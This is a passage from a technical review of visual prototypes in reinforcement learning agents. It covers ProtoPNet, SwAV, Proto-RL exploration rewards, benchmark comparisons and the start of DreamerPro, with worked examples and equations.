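# Visual prototypes in reinforcement learning agents: how they are learned, what they are used for, and whether they explain behaviour

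## What a prototype is, and how an agent learns from images

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A visual prototype is a point in the agent's internal representation that stands for a group of similar situations seen on a screen or through a camera. Researchers borrowed prototypes from computer vision and began building them into agents in 2021, first to help the agents learn and soon afterwards to show people why an agent acts as it does.

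### Learning to play Pong from pixels

Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, is a simple case of the problem. The agent moves a paddle up and down the right edge of the screen, and a built-in opponent moves another paddle on the left. At every time step the agent takes an action: up, down or stay. It receives a reward of 1 when it scores a point, −1 when the opponent scores, and 0 at all other steps. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

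$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step of the game, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now counts 0.37 times as much as a point scored now. The ball takes many steps to cross the screen, so a reward arrives long after the stroke that earned it.

Most earlier agents that worked from images relied on hand-designed features. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network without them. It received only the screen image, the change in score and the list of legal actions. The program reduced each frame from 210 by 160 colour pixels to a grey square of 84 by 84, then stacked the last four frames to form the agent's state, which is what the agent acts on at one moment. In Pong, four consecutive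 frames show which way the ball is travelling, which a single frame cannot.

The network has two layers of image filters, then a layer of 256 units, then one output for each action. Each output is an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from there. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes moves at random so that it can discover something new. After each step, the algorithm compares $Q(s,a)$ with the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate for the next state, and changes the network's weights to reduce the difference. Mnih and colleagues used one network design and one set of training settings to train agents for seven Atari games. The agents beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

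A Pong state in this form consists of 28,224 numbers (84 × 84 × 4), and the layer before the output reduces them to 256. The part of the network that does this reduction is the encoder. Its output for one state is that state's embedding, and the space of all embeddings is the latent space. Two Pong states that call for the same move can have embeddings close together even if hundreds of pixels differ because the score or the opponent's paddle has changed. Distance in latent space may therefore measure how similar two situations are. The 256 numbers are hard for a person to interpret, however, because nobody has assigned them meanings. An agent whose policy is a network of this kind, with no built-in explanation, is called a black-box agent.

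### Prototypes that people can look at

A prototype is a vector in the agent's latent space that stands for a group of similar states. In Pong, one might stand for all the states in which the ball is dropping towards the lower corner and the paddle is still too high. There are two kinds of prototype, which come from separate lines of work in computer vision and suit different purposes. An example prototype corresponds to one recorded state, so a person can look at its frames. A cluster prototype is a vector at the centre of a group of embeddings and does not correspond to any recorded state.

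Example prototypes come from image classification. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) that names the species of a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each describing one patch. ProtoPNet holds ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch vector. For every prototype the network finds the patch nearest to it, takes the squared distance $d^2$ between the two, and converts it into a similarity score:

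$$\text{similarity} = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The network multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results for each species, and picks the species with the highest total. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a prototypical woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing. A reader can trace how these scores contribute to the species total and see which comparisons determined the network's choice.

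Training runs in three stages. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes change together. The training loss penalises wrong answers and has two further terms that act on the latent space. One pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and the other pushes the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. During this stage, the weight between a prototype and its own species is fixed at 1, and the weight between a prototype and any other species at −0.5.

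The next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training photographs of the same species. Until then, a prototype is a list of numbers learned by gradient descent, and there may be no image that produces it. Projection makes it the embedding of a real patch, which can be shown as its picture. This removes the need for a decoder, a second network that an earlier prototype network used to draw its prototypes. The decoder's drawings did not look realistic on natural photographs.

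The last stage adjusts only the weights and pushes the −0.5 values towards zero. The totals then depend much more on what a bird resembles than on what it doesn't.

Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct answer stays the same if no prototype moves far and the winning species' score exceeds the runner-up's by at least $2m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$, where $m$ is the number of prototypes per species and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far a prototype may move. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is at least 13.9, so the guarantee covers only photographs where the winning species leads by a wide margin. Across six underlying networks, adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and it raised accuracy for two of the six.

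This design is attractive because the comparisons a person sees are the ones that produce the answer. An explanation fitted afterwards to a finished network doesn't guarantee this. However, the network still measures similarity in its own latent space, and later critics asked whether people see the same similarity. The design can be adapted to an agent with little change by replacing photographs with states and species with actions.

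### Prototypes that organise a latent space

Cluster prototypes come from attempts to train an image encoder without labels. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, short for swapping assignments between views. SwAV makes two altered copies of an image, called views, by random cropping, flipping, blurring and colour change. A good encoder should place both views in the same group because they come from the same picture.

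The groups are $K$ prototypes $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and the method scales them and every embedding $z$ to length 1. The dot product $z \cdot c_k$ then measures how nearly an embedding points in the direction of prototype $k$, with 1 for a perfect match. A softmax turns the dot products into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z \cdot c_k / \tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z \cdot c_j / \tau)}$$

These probabilities are a soft assignment, meaning they measure how strongly the embedding belongs to each prototype. A lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates them on fewer prototypes. For each view, the method also computes a target assignment $q$, and it trains the encoder and the prototypes so that the softmax of one view predicts the target of the other. The loss for one prediction is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, which is small when the prediction and the target agree.

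If the target were the other view's softmax, the encoder could make the two views agree by mapping every image to the same point next to one prototype. Every prediction would then be right, but the encoder would have learned nothing. SwAV prevents this collapse by balancing the targets so that all prototypes receive the same total share within each batch of images.

An example with four Pong states and two prototypes shows the arithmetic. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with prototype 1 at (1, 0) and prototype 2 at (0, 1). The dot products of an embedding with the two prototypes are then its coordinates. In states A and B the ball is moving towards the agent, and in C and D it is moving away. The encoder is early in its training and has placed all four states nearer to prototype 1. A temperature of 0.2 keeps the numbers readable.

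| State | Embedding | Softmax (prototype 1 / 2) | After one round of balancing | After three rounds | Fully balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.06 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 0.22 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| C | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.79 |
| D | (0.72, 0.69) | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.88 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
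| Total | | 3.23 / 0.77 | 2.46 / 1.54 | 2.10 / 1.90 | 2.00 / 2.00 |

The softmax gives prototype 1 a weight of $e^{5}/(e^{5}+e^{0}) = 0.99$ for state A and $e^{4}/(e^{4}+e^{3}) = 0.73$ for state C. Prototype 1 has the larger weight for all four states, and its weights add up to 3.23 out of 4. An even split would give each prototype a total of 2.

The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm reaches the even split by repeatedly rescaling the table. It multiplies all of prototype 1's entries by 2/3.23 = 0.62 and all of prototype 2's by 2/0.77 = 2.60, so that each prototype has a total of 2. State C now holds 0.45 and 0.70, which add up to 1.15, so the algorithm divides both by 1.15 to make them sum to 1, giving 0.39 and 0.61. Doing the same for the other states completes one round. These divisions leave the prototype totals slightly off 2, and further rounds shrink the error. One round is enough to move C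 and D to prototype 2, while A and B stay with prototype 1, because C and D had the smallest original entries for prototype 1.

These balanced numbers are the targets. The softmax for state C is 0.73 / 0.27 and its target after three rounds is 0.25 / 0.75, so the next training step moves the embedding of C towards prototype 2. Total collapse now gives a high loss. If the encoder put all four states exactly on prototype 1, the softmax would be 0.99 / 0.01 for each. Because these values are identical, the algorithm would have to give each state a target of 0.5 / 0.5, and the loss would be 2.51 per state, compared with 0.04 when there are two states on each prototype.

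A milder form of collapse remains possible, in which every embedding sits halfway between the prototypes and both softmax and target are 0.5 / 0.5, at a loss of 0.69. Caron and colleagues ran into it when they smoothed the targets too much. In general form, their method looks for the table of targets $Q$ that maximises

$$\mathrm{Tr}(Q^\top C^\top Z) + \varepsilon H(Q)$$

subject to equal totals for all prototypes and equal totals for all images. $C$ holds the prototypes and $Z$ the embeddings. The left-hand term rewards assigning images to prototypes that resemble them, and the entropy $H(Q)$ rewards spreading each image over several. A large $\varepsilon$ brings on the halfway collapse, so they kept it at 0.05, with a softmax temperature of 0.1, 3,000 prototypes and batches of 4,096 images. Three rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp sufficed, and with only one round training failed.

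A simple linear classifier on top of the resulting encoder reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, against 76.5% for the same network trained with labels from the start. It is less clear how much the individual prototypes mean. When Caron and colleagues froze the prototypes at random positions and trained only the encoder, accuracy in a shorter test run fell only from 73.9% to 73.1%. Raising the number of prototypes from 3,000 to 100,000 also made almost no difference. They concluded that training does not strongly push the prototypes to become categories, and that the prototypes mainly provide a way to compare different views of an image. A cluster prototype can therefore help a system learn without representing anything a person would recognise.

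A cluster prototype can be illustrated by showing the recorded states closest to it. This differs from projection because the network still computes with the free vector, and the pictures only show states near that vector.

### How people explained image-based agents before 2022

Before prototypes, the usual explanation for an agent that plays from pixels was a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made these maps by blurring one small region of the frame at a time and measuring how much the network's action scores changed. Surprisingly, as the ball approached in Pong, the map was bright around the agent's own paddle and nearly dark everywhere else, including around the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise routine that beats this one predictable opponent and might fail against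 another.

Heat maps of this kind can help people judge agents. In the same work, 31 students watched two agents play Breakout, one of which had learned to read the right move from hint pixels planted at the top of the screen. The share who picked the other agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. But the flawed agent relied on a particular part of the screen, which a heat map can show directly. A heat map that highlights the paddle in Pong does not explain why the agent moved up rather than down, or which other situations it would treat the same way.

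People tended to fill that gap by guessing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that 11 papers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They also tested the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at an opening in the wall of bricks. If the claim were true, the bright region of the saliency map should have followed the opening when they moved it, but it did not. They advised treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses.

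Decision trees offered more definite reasons. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, that ends in an action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) developed VIPER, an algorithm that distils a trained network into such a tree. VIPER collects states from play, labels each with the action the network would take, gives extra weight to states where a wrong move does the most harm, and fits a tree. It then lets the tree play and repeats the process. The tree for Pong won every point, as the network did. The researchers aimed to prove safety properties of the policy, and the tree worked well for that.

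VIPER's tree has two weaknesses as an explanation for people. The first is its size. The Pong tree has 769 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, although one can always list the rules behind a given action, nobody can work through a deep tree in their head. The second weakness matters more for image-based agents. The tree tests quantities such as the ball's position and speed instead of pixels, so another program must first extract those quantities from the screen. This is easy in Pong, but it may be most of the difficulty when the images come from a street camera.

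Neither method, then, could explain in terms a person can check why an agent that acts on raw images took a particular action. An example prototype might be able to, since it needs no hand-made features and its content is a picture of a situation.

Researchers first used prototypes to help agents explore and ignore distractions, and only later to explain their behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) introduced Proto-RL, which uses cluster prototypes to reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar states. DreamerPro, from the same year, uses them to help an agent ignore distractions such as a moving background. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses example prototypes instead, and explains the actions of a trained black-box agent by their similarity to a few recorded scenarios.

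## Proto-RL: prototypes that reward exploration, from 2021

Many tasks give no reward until the agent has done something difficult. A robot arm that earns a point only for touching a small block may move at random for a long time before it touches the block, and until then it has no reward to learn from. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, usually for reaching unfamiliar states. Proto-RL uses cluster prototypes both to compute this reward and to train the image encoder.

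### Why exploration and the encoder depend on each other

To reward unfamiliar states, an agent has to measure how unfamiliar each state is. It has to compare embeddings rather than pixels, because almost every image differs slightly from all earlier ones and would count as new in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. This requires an encoder that places similar situations close together. But an encoder can learn to do that only from varied images, and the agent collects varied images only if it explores well. If the agent has never left one corner of a maze, its encoder hasn't been trained to tell the other corners apart, so the intrinsic reward is a poor guide to where to go next.

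Yarats and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. A task reward makes it less severe by steering exploration and giving the encoder something to learn from. They wanted an agent that could prepare in an environment before anyone had chosen a task, so that one period of preparation could serve several tasks later.

Proto-RL starts with a poor encoder and improves it together with the prototypes and an exploration policy. The agent first takes 1,000 random steps. After that, each new step triggers one update of the encoder and prototypes and one update of the exploration policy, whose reward is high for states unlike those already visited. The policy then gathers more varied images for the next updates.

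### How Proto-RL learns its prototypes

A state in Proto-RL consists of three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. Four layers of image filters reduce these to 39,200, and a further layer produces an embedding $z$ of 128 numbers. Each of the 512 prototypes is a vector of the same length. The training follows SwAV, but it uses two consecutive states, $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$, instead of two altered copies of one picture. Proto-RL first shifts each image slightly at random.

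The network has to predict from the current state which prototypes the next state will belong to. A small predictor network turns $z_t$ into a vector $u_t$. The same softmax as in SwAV, again with a temperature of 0.1, then gives the predicted soft assignment $p_t$.

The target for this prediction comes from the next state. A second copy of the encoder, the target network, embeds $x_{t+1}$, and three rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp balancing convert the embedding's dot products with the prototypes into the target assignment $q_{t+1}$. Since a batch holds 512 states and there are 512 prototypes, the balancing gives each prototype a total assignment weight equivalent to one state. The loss has the same form as SwAV's, with $q_{t+1}$ as the target and $p_t$ as the prediction.

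This loss directly changes the encoder, the predictor and the prototypes. The target network's weights are instead a running average of the encoder's recent weights, so the targets change gradually. Yarats and colleagues took the target network and the predictor from BYOL, another method for training image encoders without labels. Together, the target network and predictor make the two sides of the comparison unequal, which helps prevent collapse, where every state gets the same embedding.

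Because the two states are one step apart, the encoder learns to place situations close together if the agent passes quickly from one to the other. Two positions on either side of a thin wall may look nearly identical on screen, but this loss puts some pressure on the encoder to separate them. But the prediction does not use the agent's action, so it also depends on which actions the agent tends to take under its current policy.

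### The reward for unfamiliar states

The exploration policy should visit all parts of the environment about equally often. If $d(x)$ is roughly the share of its time that the agent spends in state $x$, the aim is to maximise the entropy

$$H(d) = -\sum_x d(x) \log d(x)$$

which is highest when all the shares are equal. The agent can't tally these shares for images, because it hardly ever meets exactly the same image twice. Proto-RL therefore relies on a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy.

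Take $N$ embeddings in $q$ dimensions, and let $R_i$ be the distance from embedding $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius $R_i$ around embedding $i$ contains $k$ of the $N$ points, and its volume is proportional to $R_i^q$. The density of points there is therefore proportional to $k / (N R_i^q)$. Averaging minus the logarithm of this density over all the embeddings gives

$$\hat{H} = \frac{q}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln R_i + \text{constant}$$

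States in crowded regions have close neighbours and add little to the sum, while isolated states add a lot. An agent that seeks out isolated states will raise the entropy of its experience. Proto-RL leaves out the logarithm and uses the distance itself as the reward:

$$\hat{r}_t = \lVert z_{t+1} - \mathrm{NN}_k(z_{t+1}, Q) \rVert$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(z, Q)$ is the $k$-th nearest member of a comparison set $Q$ to $z$, and $k$ is 3. The algorithm first scales all embeddings to length 1, so the reward lies between 0 and 2.

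Proto-RL uses its prototypes to choose $Q$. The agent stores its latest 100,000 transitions, and searching through all of them at every step would be slow. APT (active pre-training), a slightly earlier method by Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel, instead compares each state with a random batch, but the batch often contains nothing from a place the agent has just discovered.

Suppose that embeddings lie on a line and the agent has stored 100 of them, 95 at position 0 and 5 at position 10. It now reaches position 10.5. For simplicity, let $k$ be 1 and let the algorithm draw four stored embeddings at random. The chance that all four come from the large group is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. The nearest one is then at 0 and the reward is 10.5. In the remaining 19% of cases, the draw includes the small group and the reward is 0.5. The reward for the same state can therefore vary by a factor of 21 from one draw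 to the next. It averages 8.6, although a stored state lies only 0.5 away.

With one prototype for each group, the algorithm can draw two embeddings near each prototype. Both groups then appear in every draw, and the reward stays at 0.5.

In the full method, each prototype $c_j$ draws one embedding from the current batch, and embedding $i$ has the probability

$$w_j^{(i)} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot c_j)}{\sum_{k} \exp(z_k \cdot c_j)}$$

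The 512 draws join a queue, $Q$, that holds the latest 2,048 draws, or four for each prototype. The preference for nearby embeddings is milder than in the example. Dot products between vectors of length 1 range from −1 to 1, and this formula has no temperature to magnify the differences, so the best-matching embedding is at most $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely to be drawn as the worst. Even if the two groups in the example pointed in opposite directions, the small group's prototype would draw from the large group 72% of the time. Four draws, two for each prototype, would then miss the small group about half the time, which is still better than 81%. A queue of 2,048 is much less likely to miss it.

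Sampling evenly also discards information about how often the agent has visited each group. A state at position 0.5, next to the large group, earns the same reward of 0.5 as the state at 10.5, although the agent has visited the large group 19 times as often. The reward encourages the agent to go beyond the groups it knows, but does less to send it back to places it has barely explored.

The exploration policy learns from this reward through soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Yarats and colleagues stop the gradients of the policy's loss from reaching the encoder and prototypes, so only next-state prediction shapes the latent space. This keeps the latent space from becoming specialised for exploration and makes it more likely to suit later tasks.

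### Experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite

Yarats and colleagues tested Proto-RL on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The agent trained for 500,000 steps without a task reward, then 500,000 steps with one. In the second phase, they froze the encoder and prototypes and trained a new policy, which started from the exploration policy's weights. Its reward was the task reward plus 0.2 times the intrinsic reward. They ran every experiment with 10 random seeds.

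There were five methods for comparison:

- random actions during the first phase
- curiosity, which rewards an agent when its own model of the environment predicts the next state badly
- APT
- Plan2Explore, the subject of *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), which explores with the help of a learned model of the environment
- DrQ, a strong method for learning from images, which received the task reward from its first step and trained for a million steps

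In the main comparison, Proto-RL beat random exploration and APT in all eight environments, curiosity in seven and DrQ in six. Proto-RL and DrQ each had a million steps of experience, but Proto-RL received the task reward for only half of its steps.

For a single task, preparation without a reward saved no experience overall. It helps when several tasks share an environment. Yarats and colleagues therefore prepared one agent for each of two environments, the walker and an arm that reaches for a toy brick, and then trained each agent separately on four tasks. After 500,000 steps with the task reward, Proto-RL was well ahead of all the other methods, including DrQ with the same number of rewarded steps. The researchers also varied the length of the preparation without a reward and found that 200,000 steps were enough for a useful encoder. On one task, making the walker run, longer preparation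 made the competing methods worse.

The result against Plan2Explore is less clear. Proto-RL reached similar scores, but Yarats and colleagues copied Plan2Explore's scores from its original publication, which used different conditions. Plan2Explore had a million steps without reward and 200,000 with it, could use task rewards in advance to train a reward model, and kept its earlier data. Yarats and colleagues wrote that a direct comparison was not meaningful.

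Yarats and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from. Without the intrinsic reward in the second phase, the agent did worse on every task tested, and much worse on tasks with rare rewards, such as swinging up a pole and reaching for the brick. It was still competitive with the other methods, so the encoder accounts for a good part of the benefit. An agent that skipped the first phase still beat DrQ but did worse than the full method. Proto-RL also covered more of the environment during the first phase. To measure this, the researchers divided the simulator's true states into cells and computed the entropy of the agent's visits to them.

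Yarats and colleagues also confirmed that sampling through prototypes gives steadier reward estimates than uniform sampling. This supports the reasoning behind the worked example, but they measured the spread of the estimates rather than the agent's eventual scores. The obvious comparison for scores is APT, which also trains its encoder differently, and they had to write their own version of it because the original code was not available. Their results show that the whole method worked well in 2021, but not how much of its advantage came from the even sampling.

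### What the prototypes show a person

Yarats and colleagues visualised Proto-RL's prototypes by showing the recorded states closest to them. In their example, a point explores a U-shaped maze, starting near the top-left corner. As exploration continued, the displayed positions spread from that corner until they covered the whole maze fairly evenly. The researchers then added a small goal at the centre and gave a reward only for reaching it. Proto-RL found the goal within 200,000 steps, while the other methods struggled.

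The display is a useful check on exploration, since an empty area on the map would show where the agent had not been. But it doesn't explain the agent's actions, because the prototypes aren't linked to particular actions and the policy uses only the encoder's output. Yarats and colleagues did not ask whether people understood the agent better after seeing its prototypes. The two later comparisons of exploration methods that include Proto-RL, from 2021 and 2026, measured only how well agents performed.

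### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

Different research groups had tested their exploration methods with different learning algorithms and tasks, which made the results hard to compare. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) implemented eight methods in one code base with the same learning algorithm. Each agent explored for up to two million steps without a task reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn one of twelve tasks with a walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm. Two of Proto-RL's inventors, Denis Yarats and Lerrel Pinto, took part, so Proto-RL's results are unlikely to be due to an unfamiliar or careless implementation.

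When the agents received exact coordinates and joint positions instead of images, Proto-RL and APT performed best after two million steps. With images, Proto-RL started well and then fell behind, as its scores on the walker tasks show. Disagreement, the other method in the table, trains five models to predict the next embedding and rewards the agent for reaching states where their predictions differ.

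| Walker task, from images | No exploration phase | Proto-RL, 100,000 steps | Proto-RL, 2 million steps | Disagreement, 100,000 steps | Disagreement, 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 81 | 293 | 223 | 80 | 339 |
| Run | 41 | 135 | 87 | 57 | 154 |
| Stand | 212 | 353 | 467 | 250 | 552 |
| Walk | 141 | 320 | 297 | 192 | 424 |

After 100,000 steps of exploration, Proto-RL had the best score of all eight methods on each of these four tasks. Extending exploration to two million steps improved only one of its scores. On the four-legged robot, Proto-RL scored lower after two million steps than an agent with no exploration phase on all four tasks, though sometimes only slightly. On jumping, for example, it scored 197 against 278.

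The same was true of other methods. Laskin and colleagues grouped the methods into three families and found that in half of their 18 comparisons, longer exploration did not help or made the agent worse. Most methods also lost between 20% and 50% of their performance when they had to learn from images instead of coordinates. This drop fits the circular problem that Proto-RL was meant to solve. Its exploration reward worked well once the agent had a good description of the state, which suggests that the learned encoder was the weaker part.

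The benchmark also differed from the original experiments in two ways that probably hurt Proto-RL. The agent had 100,000 steps with the task reward instead of 500,000, and it received no intrinsic reward during those steps. Yarats and colleagues had found that removing the intrinsic reward at this stage lowered the scores.

### World models and the low scores from images

In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) attributed the low scores to what the agents kept from the exploration phase. The agents had learned a policy, an estimate of future reward and an encoder, all for an intrinsic reward that was removed when the task began. They had not learned how the environment worked. The original Proto-RL only partly fits this diagnosis because its encoder learns by predicting the next state, although it predicts only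 one step ahead and ignores the action. The rest of the agent does fit the diagnosis.

They instead used a world model, which learns to predict future latent states and rewards. They used Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on sequences generated by its world model. A walker's physics stays the same whether the task is to stand or to run, so the world model remains useful when the reward changes.

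Scores on the benchmark, given as percentages of the score an agent reaches after long training on the task itself, improved substantially. Disagreement, the strongest of the earlier methods from images, reached 39.0% with the standard learning algorithm. Plan2Explore, which uses the same kind of reward inside Dreamer, reached 76.6%, so most of the difference must come from the world model. Rajeswar and colleagues then raised the score to 93.6% by adding a better way of adapting the agent to its task, a planner, and a different exploration reward. That reward, from *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021), is calculated directly from the world model and needs no extra network.

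Rajeswar and colleagues did not test Proto-RL with a world model. They used APT to represent methods that reward varied experience, and it also performed better with one. Much of the weakness therefore lay in the agents that used nearest-neighbour rewards, and the benchmark had not shown that the rewards themselves were a poor idea. They also pointed out that the benchmark suits world models, because the environment hardly changes between the exploration phase and the task.

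### Counting visits to clusters

*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues, 2023) kept the clusters but changed how they produce a reward. Its method, RECODE, records how often the agent has visited each cluster, which is information that sampling evenly across clusters discards.

RECODE's memory consists of cluster centres $m_l$, each with a visit count $c_l$. These centres are cluster prototypes in all but name, although the algorithm moves them by averaging instead of training them with gradients. For a new embedding $e$, it adds up the counts of nearby clusters:

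$$N(e) = \sum_l (1 + c_l)\, K(m_l, e), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(e)} + n_0}$$

The function $K$ is 1 when the embedding lies on a centre, shrinks with distance, and is 0 beyond a cut-off that adapts to the typical spacing of embeddings. The small constant $n_0$ keeps the reward finite. In the earlier example, the memory would hold one centre at 0 with 95 visits and another at 10 with 5 visits. If $n_0$ is negligible, returning to position 0 gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{96}$, or 0.10, and returning to position 10 gives $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. The reward is now about four times as large at the position the agent has rarely visited.

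After computing the reward, the algorithm updates the memory. If the embedding is close to an existing centre, that centre moves a little towards it and the cluster's count rises by 1. An embedding far from every centre starts a new cluster only with a certain probability, so a single odd image seldom creates one. To make room, the algorithm removes an old cluster, usually one with a low count, and adds its count to that of its nearest neighbour. All counts also decay slowly, because the encoder keeps changing during training and the memory would otherwise fill with clusters that no current embedding can reach.

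The encoder also differs from Proto-RL's in that it learns to identify which action the agent took between two observations. Representing things the agent can't influence, such as the on-screen timer in the Atari game Pitfall!, does little to help with this task. For three-dimensional environments, Saade and colleagues developed a version that uses longer sequences of observations and actions.

RECODE exceeded human performance on all eight Atari games in a set known for difficult exploration, and was the first agent to reach the end of Pitfall!. It also exceeded human performance on six of the eight tasks in DM-HARD-8, a set of three-dimensional worlds where the agent must use objects to reach an apple. Its memory held 50,000 clusters for Atari and 200,000 for the three-dimensional tasks, compared with Proto-RL's 512 prototypes. Some clusters dated back thousands of games.

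These experiments separate the reward from the encoder more cleanly than those on Proto-RL. Saade and colleagues gave their better encoder to Never Give Up, an earlier agent that combines short-term and long-term measures of novelty. Its scores on the three-dimensional tasks rose considerably, but RECODE still scored higher with either encoder, so the cluster memory also contributed. In another test, they added a panel of random noise to the screen in Montezuma's Revenge. Never Give Up performed much worse, while RECODE's average score held up, though it varied more from run to run. The main comparisons did not include Proto-RL, and the tasks are very different from walking and reaching, so the results don't establish whether RECODE or Proto-RL is better.

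### Exploration from images in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have looked for latent spaces that exist before exploration begins, which would reduce the circular problem. *Just Cluster It* (2024) combines clustering with representations from pre-trained networks. Concept-driven exploration (*CDE*, 2025) gives the agent outlines of the objects that matter for its task, some of them drawn by a vision-language model. The agent learns to reconstruct these outlines, and its exploration reward is the reconstruction error, capped at 1. The error tends to be high in unfamiliar states, so the agent looks for new situations that involve the relevant objects. With CDE, a person can at least name what the novelty is about, which is rarely possible with a cluster prototype.

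Proto-RL is still used for comparison. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of exploration in fruit flies, includes a version of it with the original 512 prototypes and queue of 2,048 candidates. The most informative recent test is in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), which put 24 intrinsic rewards into the same Dreamer agent. After exploration, the agent kept its world model and its stored experience but had to learn a new policy for its task.

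They measured how much exploration helped in nine settings, which combined three kinds of world model with three environments: a walker controlled from joint positions, the same walker controlled from images, and Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. The gain is the score of the agent that explored first minus the score of an agent trained from scratch for the same number of task steps, as a percentage of the score after full training on the task. Proto-RL's average gain was 25.8%, compared with 23.8% for Never Give Up, 19.8% for Disagreement, 17.7% for a simple form of curiosity and −1.7% for a method modelled on APT.

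Keller and colleagues changed how APT learns its embeddings, and they warn that such differences prevent a simple explanation of the scores. The large gap between Proto-RL and the APT-like method is therefore not quite the test of prototypes that was missing in 2021. Proto-RL's lead over Never Give Up is also small for an average of nine varied settings. In Craftax, where progress depends on long chains of steps, Never Give Up was the best method, scoring 15.8 after 500,000 steps on the task, against 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch.

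Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family of rewards overall. Their summary ranks the best four methods in each family, which favours curiosity somewhat because it had nine methods to choose from. Proto-RL's family had only four, so its ranking included the weak APT-like method. They found that no reward was best everywhere. In a simulated kitchen, Proto-RL was the only one of the 24 to have any success with one of the stove burners, with a success rate of 20%.

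Current work therefore still seems to use prototypes, at least as a source of exploration rewards, though a single comparison is weak evidence about the whole field. Their role in learning the latent space has changed. In the 2021 design, the prototypes trained the encoder and also selected the states for the reward. In the agents of Keller and colleagues, the world model trains the encoder, and the prototypes organise a separate set of features built on top of it. They influence the world model only through the experience that the agent collects. The world model that worked best with curiosity and with Proto-RL's family learns by reconstructing the whole image, including any parts irrelevant to the task. DreamerPro had already tried replacing that reconstruction with prototypes in 2021.

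## DreamerPro: prototypes that help an agent ignore distractions, from 2021

Distractions are visual content irrelevant to the task, such as the forklifts and people passing a warehouse robot that has to pick up a box. They cause particular trouble for a world model that learns by redrawing each image, because it has to redraw the distractions too. *DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) removed the redrawing from Dreamer and trained its world model to predict which prototypes each image belongs to.

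### Why redrawing images wastes a world model's capacity

Dreamer receives one image $o_t$ and one reward $r_t$ at each step. Instead of stacking frames, it keeps a memory $h_t$ that summarises earlier images and actions. A second vector, $s_t$, holds what the current image adds. Together they form the latent state from which the policy chooses an action. Dreamer trains the policy on imaginary sequences that its world model generates. At each imaginary step, the model predicts $s_t$ from $h_t$ without an image, and then predicts the reward.

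The world model itself learns from recorded sequences, by maximising

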